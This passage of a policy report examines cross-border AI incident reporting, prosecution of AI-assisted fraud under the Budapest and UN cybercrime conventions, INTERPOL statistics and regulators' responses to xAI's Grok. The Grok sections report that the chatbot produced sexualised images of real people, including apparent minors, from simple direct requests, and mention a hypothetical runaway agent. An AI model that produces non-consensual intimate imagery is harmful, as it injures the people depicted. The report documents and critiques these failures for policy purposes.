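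A notice that describes an unrepaired flaw would help attackers if it leaked, so the affected country should get the details first and everyone else a general warning until the flaw is fixed. The emails from Canberra show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A good rule would set in advance who may announce an incident and when, and limit how long either side can ask the other to keep quiet.

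### Proposals for AI incidents

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, advocates common reporting frameworks, secure channels for sharing information, early-warning systems and coordinated responses. The Medicare case directly supports the first two. A standard form sent to a known, secure address would have been much better than an email to a public inbox. A shared form would also make reports from different companies comparable, which the UN panel needs in order to look for patterns. The framework would also need a legal duty to report, because a form alone doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

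Chatham House, a British policy institute, is more concerned with crises, when leaders have no time to negotiate from scratch. It recommends drafting agreements now so they are ready when needed. Its example is the Montreal Protocol's amendment on gases known as HFCs, whose text existed years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. The nuclear convention is perhaps a better example. Governments agreed on it within five months of Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the same subject the year before.

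Chatham House also suggests that the UN's digital technology office write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which would not need a treaty, and that leaders set up emergency lines like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's runaway agent looked like an attack by the American government. It would have done little in the Medicare case, because Marles and Altman were in the same room but there was no obligation to speak.

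Chatham House proposes rapid-response teams drawn from AI safety institutes in allied countries, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. This is probably the quickest proposal to carry out because these institutes already work together and have agreements with developers. The teams could examine a developer's logs and advise the victim on what to shut down. However, they would mostly serve the allied countries. Governments in Africa or Latin America would need a right to request their help, and the visits would need funding.

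Mengesha wants organisations to disclose their plans before anything goes wrong. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each filing would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the filings to look for gaps. Organisations with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

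One scenario might be that a developer discovers an old intrusion into a foreign government's website. In honest filings, OpenAI would have said that it would finish its investigation before telling the victim, and Services Australia would have said that it checked the relevant inbox once a day. Anyone who read both filings could have predicted the delay and asked both organizations to change their plans. This is an easy way to find such problems, and Mengesha argues that such openness may substantially improve coordination even without legal commitments.

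The registry would be less useful if companies filed vague plans, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies value ambiguity when bargaining with regulators and competitors. Mengesha also acknowledges that badly chosen triggers either cause false alarms or let harm build up unnoticed. The plans would go out of date unless someone paid to maintain them. An American registry would probably not include Services Australia, so authorities in different countries would have to exchange filings, some of which describe exactly how a government would respond to an attack. Close allies might do that, but other countries would more likely share only a contact number, the kinds of incident that would prompt a call and the deadline by which they promise to make it.

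## Investigating and prosecuting AI-assisted crime across borders

A company can email a foreign government to warn it about a crime, but prosecutors need evidence that a court will accept. If that evidence is abroad, the police usually have to ask another government to collect it. Most of the rules for these requests, and most of the delays, existed before today's AI.

### A fraud in four countries

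Suppose a group in country B uses an American company's chatbot to pose as a lonely engineer. A retired teacher in country A sends the engineer $60,000, which goes to a bank account in country C. The police in country A have the teacher's phone and the account number. The company's records in the United States may include the group's email addresses, payment details and IP addresses, as well as conversations that reveal its plans and other victims.

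Keo Vanthan of Cambodia's interior ministry told a conference in September that scam groups frequently operate in one country, target victims in another, use servers in a third and traffic workers from a fourth, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Expands Digital Evidence Sharing in Global Crackdown on Tech Fraud* (2026).

The police in A should first try to freeze the money, because the group can move it within hours. D's bank may agree to hold it. In many countries the financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments, can also block a transfer for a few days. A longer freeze usually requires a court order. In Africa, getting the order often takes weeks to months, according to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026).

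Urgent requests can work much faster. INTERPOL, through which police in 196 countries exchange information, runs a system for stopping payments. In July 2024, a company in Singapore sent $42.3 million to a fraudster's account in Timor-Leste and discovered the fraud four days later. Within two days of the company's report to the police, the authorities in Timor-Leste had withheld $39 million. In another operation described by INTERPOL, the authorities froze an account to stop a $7.9 million fraud against a petroleum company. Smaller losses, such as $60,000 stolen from a retired teacher, are less likely to get such quick attention.

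The account holder in D may be a "money mule", someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. Criminals recruit many mules through fake job adverts. INTERPOL cites a survey of people in Africa who had encountered fraud, in which only 12% understood the legal consequences of being a mule. Arresting the account holder may therefore reveal little about the group.

### Getting the chatbot records

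The police also need to stop the AI company from deleting its records. They can ask for urgent preservation, which means the company keeps a copy but does not hand it over yet. Members of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, must keep a contact point open day and night for such requests and preserve the data for at least 60 days while the foreign police prepare a formal request. But the records may already be gone if the company deletes conversations after 30 days and the teacher takes two months to accept that the engineer doesn't exist.

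To obtain the records, A normally uses mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence:

1. Investigators in A describe the crime, the account and the evidence they want. Their justice ministry translates the request and sends it to the US Department of Justice.

2. American officials check that the request complies with the relevant treaty and American law. They may send it back for more facts.

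3. An American prosecutor asks a judge for an order. To get the contents of messages, the prosecutor generally has to show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime.

4. The company produces the records, and the American authorities forward them to A.

In 2013, President Obama's review group on surveillance found that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil cross-border requests for evidence. A year later the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental organisation behind the Budapest Convention, found that six to 24 months was normal among the treaty's members. Those estimates are old, but Glen Prichard, who heads cybercrime work at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), said that such requests can still take months, while electronic evidence can disappear within hours (Kemelova, 2026, *AI Reshapes Cybercrime Faster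 Than Governments Can Respond, UNODC Expert Says*).

The delays add up when one request depends on the answer to another. Police in country A may not know that the operators are in country B until the American records arrive. If each request takes 10 months, the police in B will search the operators' office 20 months after A first asked for help, and the group will probably have moved by then.

There are some shortcuts. American companies may choose to give foreign police basic account details without a court order, though generally not the contents of messages. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send orders directly to American companies. A developer that has detected the group can also tip off the police in B, who can open their own case without waiting for A.

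### When the act must be a crime in both countries

A country may refuse to help unless the act is a crime under both its own law and the requesting country's, a requirement called dual criminality. The offence can have a different name in each country, as long as what the suspect did is a crime in both. The teacher's case should easily meet this requirement because fraud is a crime almost everywhere, whether a person or a chatbot writes the messages.

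Other uses of AI are harder to investigate across borders. INTERPOL found that the cybercrime laws of some African jurisdictions don't cover the creation of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). If someone in such a country makes fake nude pictures of a woman abroad, the police there may have no power to search the maker's computer. But dual criminality also protects people from oppressive foreign laws. A country with a free press can use it to refuse to help find someone who insulted a foreign president.

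Once A has identified the operators, it can ask B to extradite them for trial. B's courts will usually check that the case meets the dual criminality requirement, that the offence is serious enough and that the case isn't political. Appeals can take years. Many countries won't extradite their own citizens but may prosecute them at home. If B does this, A has to send it the evidence.

In 2025, police in Côte d'Ivoire arrested four people over the sextortion of an American teenager in 2022. Sextortion means threatening to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or obeys. INTERPOL calls the case one of the first transnational prosecutions of its kind in Africa, and the arrests alone took about three years.

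The teacher's money would still be in D. A freeze only stops anyone from moving it, so A usually needs a court judgment and D's help to confiscate and return it. If the freeze expires first, the group may be able to withdraw the money.

### The Budapest and UN conventions

Treaties can shorten cross-border investigations and prosecutions by getting countries to define crimes similarly, give their police similar powers and answer each other's requests. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) compares the Budapest Convention with the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime. Budapest had 78 parties by early 2025, but China, India and Russia had not joined. Some governments in the global South regard it as a European treaty because they had no part in negotiating it.

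Russia circulated a draft UN treaty on cybercrime in 2017. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and European countries opposed. After three years of talks, the assembly adopted the convention by consensus in December 2024.

| | Budapest Convention | Its second protocol (2022) | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | Nine kinds, including hacking, computer fraud, child abuse material and copyright infringement | No new ones | Eleven: the same without copyright, plus grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent and laundering proceeds |
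| Evidence powers | Preserving, producing, searching and intercepting data | Direct requests to foreign companies for subscriber details; emergency disclosure; joint investigations | Similar to Budapest, plus freezing and confiscating proceeds |
| Crimes for which members share electronic evidence | Any crime | Any crime | The eleven offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
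| Safeguards | National law must protect human rights and keep powers proportionate | Detailed rules on personal data | Similar to Budapest, plus a clause against using the treaty to suppress rights |
| Who can join | Council of Europe members, the four other countries that negotiated it, and countries that every existing party accepts | Parties to Budapest | All UN members |

The second protocol would help A most with the chatbot records. If both A and the United States had ratified it, and neither had opted out of the relevant article, A's police could ask the AI company directly for the subscriber's name, address and payment details. If the company did not answer within 30 days, A could turn to the US government. The UN convention has no equivalent to these direct requests, as an article published by the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh acknowledges. The requests don't cover conversations,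 but subscriber details might be enough to show A that the group was in B.

The UN convention could help more with B and D if they are not parties to the Budapest Convention, but it is not yet in force. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories, including Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of EU members, but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Progress may speed up, since the UN's convention on organised crime also needed 40 ratifications and took effect less than three years after opening for signature.

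The United States had not signed the convention, so even 40 ratifications would not oblige the American government to help foreign police obtain records from OpenAI or Anthropic. This greatly limits the convention's value for investigating AI misuse. Country A would still have to rely on the Budapest Convention, on a separate treaty with the United States, or on American goodwill.

### Human-rights objections to the UN convention

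Suppose a journalist flees to country E, and her home country punishes "spreading false information" with up to five years in prison. That penalty makes the offense a serious crime under the convention, so her government could ask E for her emails and location data. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) warns that governments will use the convention in this way to pursue their critics abroad.

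E could refuse. The convention lets a country decline a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo note that the convention's ban on using the treaty to suppress free expression has no precedent in earlier UN crime conventions. During the final negotiations, Iran forced seven votes on the human-rights safeguards, but only about twenty countries voted against the safeguards each time.

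These protections depend on the people who handle the requests. An official in E might not recognise a political case if the request described the journalist as a fraud suspect, or E's government might be happy to help with one. The convention leaves important details to national law, such as whether a judge must approve a search in advance. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* adds that governments left key definitions open, which postpones many of the hardest questions until countries apply the treaty.

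CEPA, an American think tank, objected during the negotiations that the proposed UN convention lacked Budapest's requirements for due process and the rule of law. This criticism seems to fit the final treaty's membership rules better than its wording. Both treaties leave most safeguards to national law, and Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that human-rights experts had long criticised Budapest for lacking stronger ones. Budapest even lets members request electronic evidence of minor crimes, which the UN convention mostly doesn't. But Budapest's members examine an applicant country's laws and can refuse to admit it, whereas any UN member can join the UN convention.

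Supporters reply that a treaty limited to countries with good laws cannot reach many of the places where criminals work. Cambodia, for example, signed the UN convention but was not a party to the Budapest Convention when the UN adopted its own. The European Union says the two treaties complement each other. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that blocking the UN convention would have helped Russia claim that international law does not regulate cybercrime.

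The final text was also much narrower than Russia wanted. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, reports that Russia asked for a treaty against extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got one that covers hacking and fraud. Techdirt strongly opposes the convention but credits democratic governments with removing some of the worst proposed crimes.

Authoritarian governments can already exchange information about dissidents without a treaty. The treaty probably adds the most danger in countries that would feel obliged to answer a request but have few staff to check its purpose. Its benefit is also uncertain, because a government that shelters scammers can still delay or refuse requests. If members published how many requests they received and refused, and for which crimes, outsiders could judge how countries were using the treaty.

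### The January 2027 meeting

Governments are already preparing to expand the convention. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* calendar lists a first session to negotiate a further protocol in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* says the protocol could add offences, rules on cooperation or safeguards.

*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) summarises the main proposals. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It also suggests that companies providing advertising, technical support or payments could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's list includes extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, the criminal use of AI, and a catch-all for other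 harmful acts online. Brazil has raised online violence against women and children.

The European Union wants evidence of a gap before governments add offences. Britain suggests asking whether the UN Cybercrime Convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave the gap open. The United States considers the protocol talks premature because nobody has tested the convention in practice, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

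That objection is hard to answer while the treaty still needs 37 ratifications. The first real requests would show whether countries fail to help because the law has a gap, because they suspect a political motive, or because nobody reads the requests. A new offence would be justified only if the law has a gap.

The committee also hasn't agreed on rules of procedure for meetings of the convention's members. It tried and failed in January 2026, particularly over the role of outside groups such as human-rights organisations. GI-TOC, which researches organised crime, reports that the committee's chair said cybercriminals were "cheering" the result. If outside groups have little access, governments will mostly be judging their own use of the treaty.

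### What the African figures measure

The scale of AI-assisted crime is harder to establish than headlines suggest. INTERPOL (2026) states in a press release that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa, and Muncaster (2026) repeats the claim in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, but the underlying survey almost certainly measured something other than the share of crimes that AI enables.

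INTERPOL sent the survey to 49 African member countries, and 36 responded. One question covered how often AI featured in cybercrime cases. "Occasionally" was the answer from 47% of respondents and "frequently" from 8%, which match 17 and three of the 36 countries. The combined 55% therefore appears to mean that 20 countries had seen AI in cases at least occasionally. A country where one case in fifty involved AI could have answered "occasionally".

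INTERPOL also uses "involved" broadly, to cover AI use "in some capacity", which could mean anything from correcting an email's grammar to cloning a relative's voice. Many police forces would struggle to recognise either, since only 22% of digital forensic units had working knowledge of AI-driven threats. The true share of crimes that involve AI could be well above or below 55%.

INTERPOL's report also states that losses rose from $192 million to $484 million, and victims from 35,000 to 87,000, between 2024 and 2025. It cites a Microsoft report for the losses, but the figures closely match the results of two police operations. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) describes Operation Serengeti, in which police in 19 African countries identified more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses worldwide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime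 Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests* reports 87,858 victims and $484,965,199 in losses for the 2025 follow-up, Serengeti 2.0.

If the figures do come from these operations, they measure what the police uncovered over a few months, not how much crime there was in a year. One case could explain the whole increase. During Serengeti 2.0, investigators broke up a network in Zambia that had taken about $300 million from 60,000 people. Without that case, the 2025 total would have been about $185 million, slightly less than in 2024. In its report, INTERPOL separately estimates that cybercrime did at least $5 billion of direct damage across Africa in 2025, more than ten times the $484 million.

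INTERPOL's figures for Asia and the South Pacific have a similar problem. The subtitle of another press release (INTERPOL, 2026) puts cybercrime at over 30% of all recorded crime in the region, but according to the body text, more than half of the countries surveyed reported a share of 30%. That result counts all countries equally, whatever their size, so it does not give the region's overall share.

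The African survey is more useful on what the police lack than on the total amount of crime, because police know their own offices better. Of the agencies that responded, 94% reported having too few digital forensic tools. Only 17% of countries had a cybercrime unit with more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten. Cross-border cooperation was the biggest barrier to successful investigations for 89% of respondents. Police forces have an incentive to report shortages when they want larger budgets, but a unit of ten people cannot trace many international payments.

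### Scam centres

Scam centres are workplaces where organised groups run online fraud on a large scale. In Southeast Asia, many of the workers were promised ordinary jobs by recruiters, then held in guarded compounds and forced to defraud strangers. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to work this way. UNODC estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion that year. The range is wide because many victims never go to the police.

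Such centres exist elsewhere too. In INTERPOL's African survey, 72% of countries reported them, though this includes 14% that called them only "slightly present".

AI can help these groups translate messages, write scripts and keep many conversations going at once. If more of them use a model to chat as their fake profiles, as the Chinese dating-app studio did with Claude, they may need fewer captive workers and so traffic fewer people. But police could find it harder to locate scammers in a small flat than in a guarded compound, and they would have fewer escaped workers to interview.

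Raids on the compounds create a legal difficulty because a worker who sent the teacher's messages may have committed fraud, but possibly under threat of violence. Investigators need to separate the workers from the managers, protect trafficking victims and ask the victims' home countries for help. They also need the phones and servers intact, because these may hold the only evidence linking a manager to the people abroad who lost money.

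Cambodia passed a law against online scams in April 2026. Keo Vanthan says it closes earlier legal gaps and strengthens controls on money laundering. The number of scam compound owners convicted will be a better test of the law than the number of workers arrested.

### Police operations and new alliances

Joint operations have worked without the UN convention. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports that Serengeti 2.0 brought together investigators from 18 African countries and Britain, who arrested 1,209 people and recovered $97.4 million, about a fifth of the losses they identified. Security companies and nonprofits also took part, including Fortinet, Kaspersky and the Shadowserver Foundation.

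allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) uses this success to argue that African countries need preparation more than they need new agreements. The African Union already has a cybersecurity treaty, the Malabo Convention, in force since 2023. The article proposes regular exercises in which police, banks, regulators and phone companies respond together to a simulated attack. An exercise could reveal, for instance, that a bank will not freeze an account without a form that the police have never seen. It would not give a court the power to order the freeze, so countries with outdated laws would still have to change them.

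INTERPOL's members also agreed on two measures at their general assembly in Hong Kong. On 30 November 2026 they voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice permanent, according to *香江畔共绘全球安全“同心圆”*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (奚 and 肖, 2026). Police use a Silver Notice to ask other countries for help in finding a suspect's assets. In the teacher's case, it might lead them to a flat that the group's leader bought with the proceeds. The notice does not freeze assets by itself, so the country where the flat is would still have to act under its own law.

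On 3 December, the members adopted a resolution on crime and terrorism that use AI. The INTERPOL (2026) statement on the assembly lists it among the key resolutions. 奚 and 肖 report that the resolution recommends closer joint enforcement, more intelligence sharing and work with technology companies and AI developers. Its recommendations do not legally oblige anyone to answer a request, but they could help a police chief justify assigning staff to the work.

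China launched an international alliance against telecom and online fraud in September 2026. It has strong reasons to want one because many scam groups in Southeast Asia target Chinese citizens. It has already brought home suspected leaders of gambling and fraud groups from abroad. The alliance could give police in the region quicker contacts, including in countries outside the Budapest Convention. Its value to a teacher in country A depends on whether members will freeze money and share evidence for foreign victims as readily as for Chinese ones. The human-rights concerns about the UN convention apply here too, particularly if governments return suspects without a court hearing.

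### Whether AI needs new offences

Existing law already covers most of what criminals do with AI. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the UN convention is technology-neutral, so its offences can apply whether or not the offender used AI. The Budapest Convention's definition of computer fraud likewise doesn't depend on who or what wrote the message.

One plausible gap is that both conventions make it a crime to supply tools designed primarily for hacking, but not tools designed primarily for fraud. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to run romance scams and sells it to strangers might therefore escape prosecution, unless a prosecutor can prove that the seller knowingly helped with a particular fraud. A new offence could close this gap, but it should cover only tools built mainly for fraud, because almost any chatbot can write romantic messages.

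Fake intimate images are another example, because the UN convention's offence covers recordings that were private when someone made them, and it is doubtful whether that includes images generated by software. INTERPOL reports that financial losses among young sextortion victims in Ghana rose fivefold in 2025, largely because criminals made fake images from the victims' social media photos. Extortion laws should cover the threats, but a country might still need a new law against making or sharing the images when nobody demands money.

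China's proposed offence of spreading false information with AI has a much weaker justification. A lie can do as much harm when a person writes it, and a government could use the offence to punish critics who had only used AI to edit an article. The offence would also give that government a new ground for requesting the critics' data from abroad. If a lie is part of a fraud, countries can already prosecute the fraud.

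INTERPOL's survey suggests some demand for new laws. Among responding countries, 31% called for urgent reform in areas including AI-facilitated fraud, digital evidence and access to data abroad. But 83% already had dedicated cybercrime laws, and far more respondents complained about forensic tools and cross-border cooperation than about missing offences.

The teacher's case also suggests that faster procedures should come first. With direct access to subscriber details under the Budapest Convention's second protocol, A might learn in one month, instead of ten, that the operators were in B. B's police could then search the office after 11 months instead of 20. A new AI offence would not shorten either wait. B could shorten the remaining ten months by hiring more people to process foreign requests and by letting its police preserve evidence on the day A calls.

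## Regulating an AI service that operates in many countries

Police investigate offenders one at a time, which works poorly against a product that makes abusive images for anyone who asks. Regulators can instead try to make the company change the product. In January 2026, governments in Europe, Asia and the Americas tried this with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI also owned the social network X and had built Grok into it, and X's users had discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them.

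### How many images Grok made

X launched Grok's image-editing feature on 29 December 2025. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a user could take an ordinary photo from a stranger's post, have Grok sexualise it and share the result on X.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, was among the first to measure Grok's output. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed someone wearing very little, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger.

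The best-known estimate is that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, which used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 images and judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes how CCDH then applied that share to all 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. In the sample, 101 sexualised images appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

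If the sample was random, the true number of child images could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. Misjudging ages from pictures could add more error. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images, or 41% of Grok's posts, but counted only images of women.

Neither figure is a count of illegal images. CCDH did not say how many people had consented, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis, and a picture of an adult in a bikini is lawful in many countries even if she has not consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, a stronger claim than CCDH's method can support. A much lower true figure would still mean thousands of sexualised images of children in eleven days.

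### What the company and governments did

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches image editing with Grok |
| 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| By 12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
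| 16 January | California's attorney general orders xAI to stop creating and distributing the images |
| 23 January | A group of 35 American attorneys general demands that xAI stop and remove what remains |
| February | French investigators raid X's offices in Paris |
| 14 October | Ofcom says it is now deciding whether X broke the law |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue xAI's successor companies, X and their owner, SpaceX |
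| 2 December | The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps starts to apply |
| 3 December | The EU's own investigation of X is still undecided |

Charging for the feature probably reduced the number of images, though it did not make Grok refuse any requests. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that verified users made only 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10%.

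The improvement was mostly on X. A companion page, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), says Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the researchers were still finding images of people they suspected were minors. Some old images also stayed up. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

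The problem continued after January. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes such images on the platform in June. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation, which found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

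Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that X's safety team blamed users in November for "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some users may have done so, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests had been enough.

### Blocking and fines

Blocking was the fastest power that any government used. A government orders internet providers to stop connecting people to a service, and it doesn't need the company's cooperation. Indonesia and Malaysia did this within about two weeks of the launch. Some governments lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Blocking therefore seems to have worked as a bargaining tool. But a block also cuts people off from the service's lawful uses, and people can use a VPN to get around it.

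Fines are slower because the company has a right to defend itself. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the site if X doesn't comply. It must first gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider X's reply. Ofcom opened its case two weeks after the launch and was still deciding nine months later (Ofcom, 2026). During the investigation, it found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, and X changed its systems. This was a real result, but it did not address whether Grok makes sexual images.

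The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If the European Commission agrees that Grok should have been in those reports, it could fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

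The Commission's delay is not unusual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) describes several actions against other companies, including a €200 million fine for the shopping site Temu. However, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces only preliminary findings on scam advertisements, in proceedings that began in April 2024. A procedure that takes more than two years may deter other companies, but it is too slow to stop millions of images from appearing within two weeks.

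India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, punish offending users, review Grok's technology and governance, and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The ministry does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

The United States has the most direct power over xAI because the company is based there. California's attorney general acted within three weeks of the launch. A month later, the office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped and said xAI still allowed paying subscribers to make some sexualised content, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

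Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November. Popular AI explains that both rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. A suit over misleading assurances is probably easier to defend against free-speech objections than one over the images themselves, although Oregon also argues that it was unlawful to offer Grok with such weak safeguards. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, so the total penalty depends heavily on how the courts count violations. If Oregon's courts counted ten false assurances, SpaceX would pay at most $250,000, but if they counted 10,000 violations, it could pay $250 million.

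### App stores, payments and users

A government can also pressure the companies that a service depends on. American senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X from their app stores, but the letter had no legal force, and X appears to have stayed in both. Removal would have been a drastic step, since most people on X were not using it to digitally undress anyone. People could also have kept using the website.

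Payment companies might have been a better target for governments after 9 January, when only subscribers could generate images on X. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub in December 2020 after reports of child abuse videos there, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified users. No government seems to have publicly pressed payment companies to act against X. Card companies can act quickly, but this is risky because they can cut off a lawful business without a hearing.

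Finally, a state can prosecute the users. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-made images, without their consent. But police need to know who made an image and where that person is. xAI sends reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes tips to police. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the centre, more than 90% of xAI's reports lack the information needed to make them useful. In July xAI itself sued a user, accusing them of making child abuse images with Grok. One lawsuit is a small response to thousands of images, and a regulator could probably help the state prosecute more users by making xAI file complete reports.

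### The EU ban on nudification apps

A state can regulate a foreign company by setting conditions for access to its own market. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. Legislators added the Act's ban on nudification tools through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026).

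The EU ban on AI nudification apps covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The Law Society of Ireland explains in *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) that a company may not offer a system made to produce such material, or any other system without reasonable measures to prevent its production. The ban also applies to those who deploy AI systems. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate measures.

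The requirement for reasonable measures matters most for a system like Grok, which has many lawful uses. In *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, Burton notes doubts about whether Britain's own planned ban would cover such multi-purpose systems.

Still, the EU ban might not have covered much of what Grok produced in January. AI Forensics counted people in minimal attire, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may not show her intimate parts. The narrow definition protects more expression, such as an unflattering cartoon of a politician at the beach, but it leaves some humiliating images to other laws. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 and could clarify which images the ban covers.

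National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. Victims can complain to them or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The threat of a fine is credible against X, which has offices and advertisers in Europe, but someone who runs a website anonymously from outside the EU can ignore it.

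### Small foreign apps and open-weight tools

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. One day is too soon to judge the law, although the operators had known the date for months.

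Many of these sites ask users to tick a box confirming that they have consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test can't show that the sites would break the law, because the person in the picture did not exist. Regulators have the same problem, because a proper test requires photographs of real people. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full access to how the sites process images or letting testers use photographs that volunteers donate for the purpose.

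The EU can do more about the companies that help these sites reach customers, because those companies have a great deal to lose in Europe. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. If they act, the sites may survive but will be harder to find. The companies would have to keep acting, since an operator can move to a new address within hours.

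At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The EU can act against a website that offers such a model to Europeans, but it can do much less about a person who runs one at home. The AI Act's rules for deployers generally exclude personal, non-professional use, which leaves that person's conduct to ordinary criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, the sharing of manipulated sexual images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. Police will usually learn of the images only after someone has shared them.

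### Would coordination have helped?

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) argues that the Grok case was a failure of coordination. Each government acted under its own law and on its own timetable, and none could act for the others. xAI responded by restricting images where they were illegal. The article proposes that AI safety institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when AI harm crosses a border, and that agreements oblige regulators to respond when a foreign counterpart identifies a serious harm.

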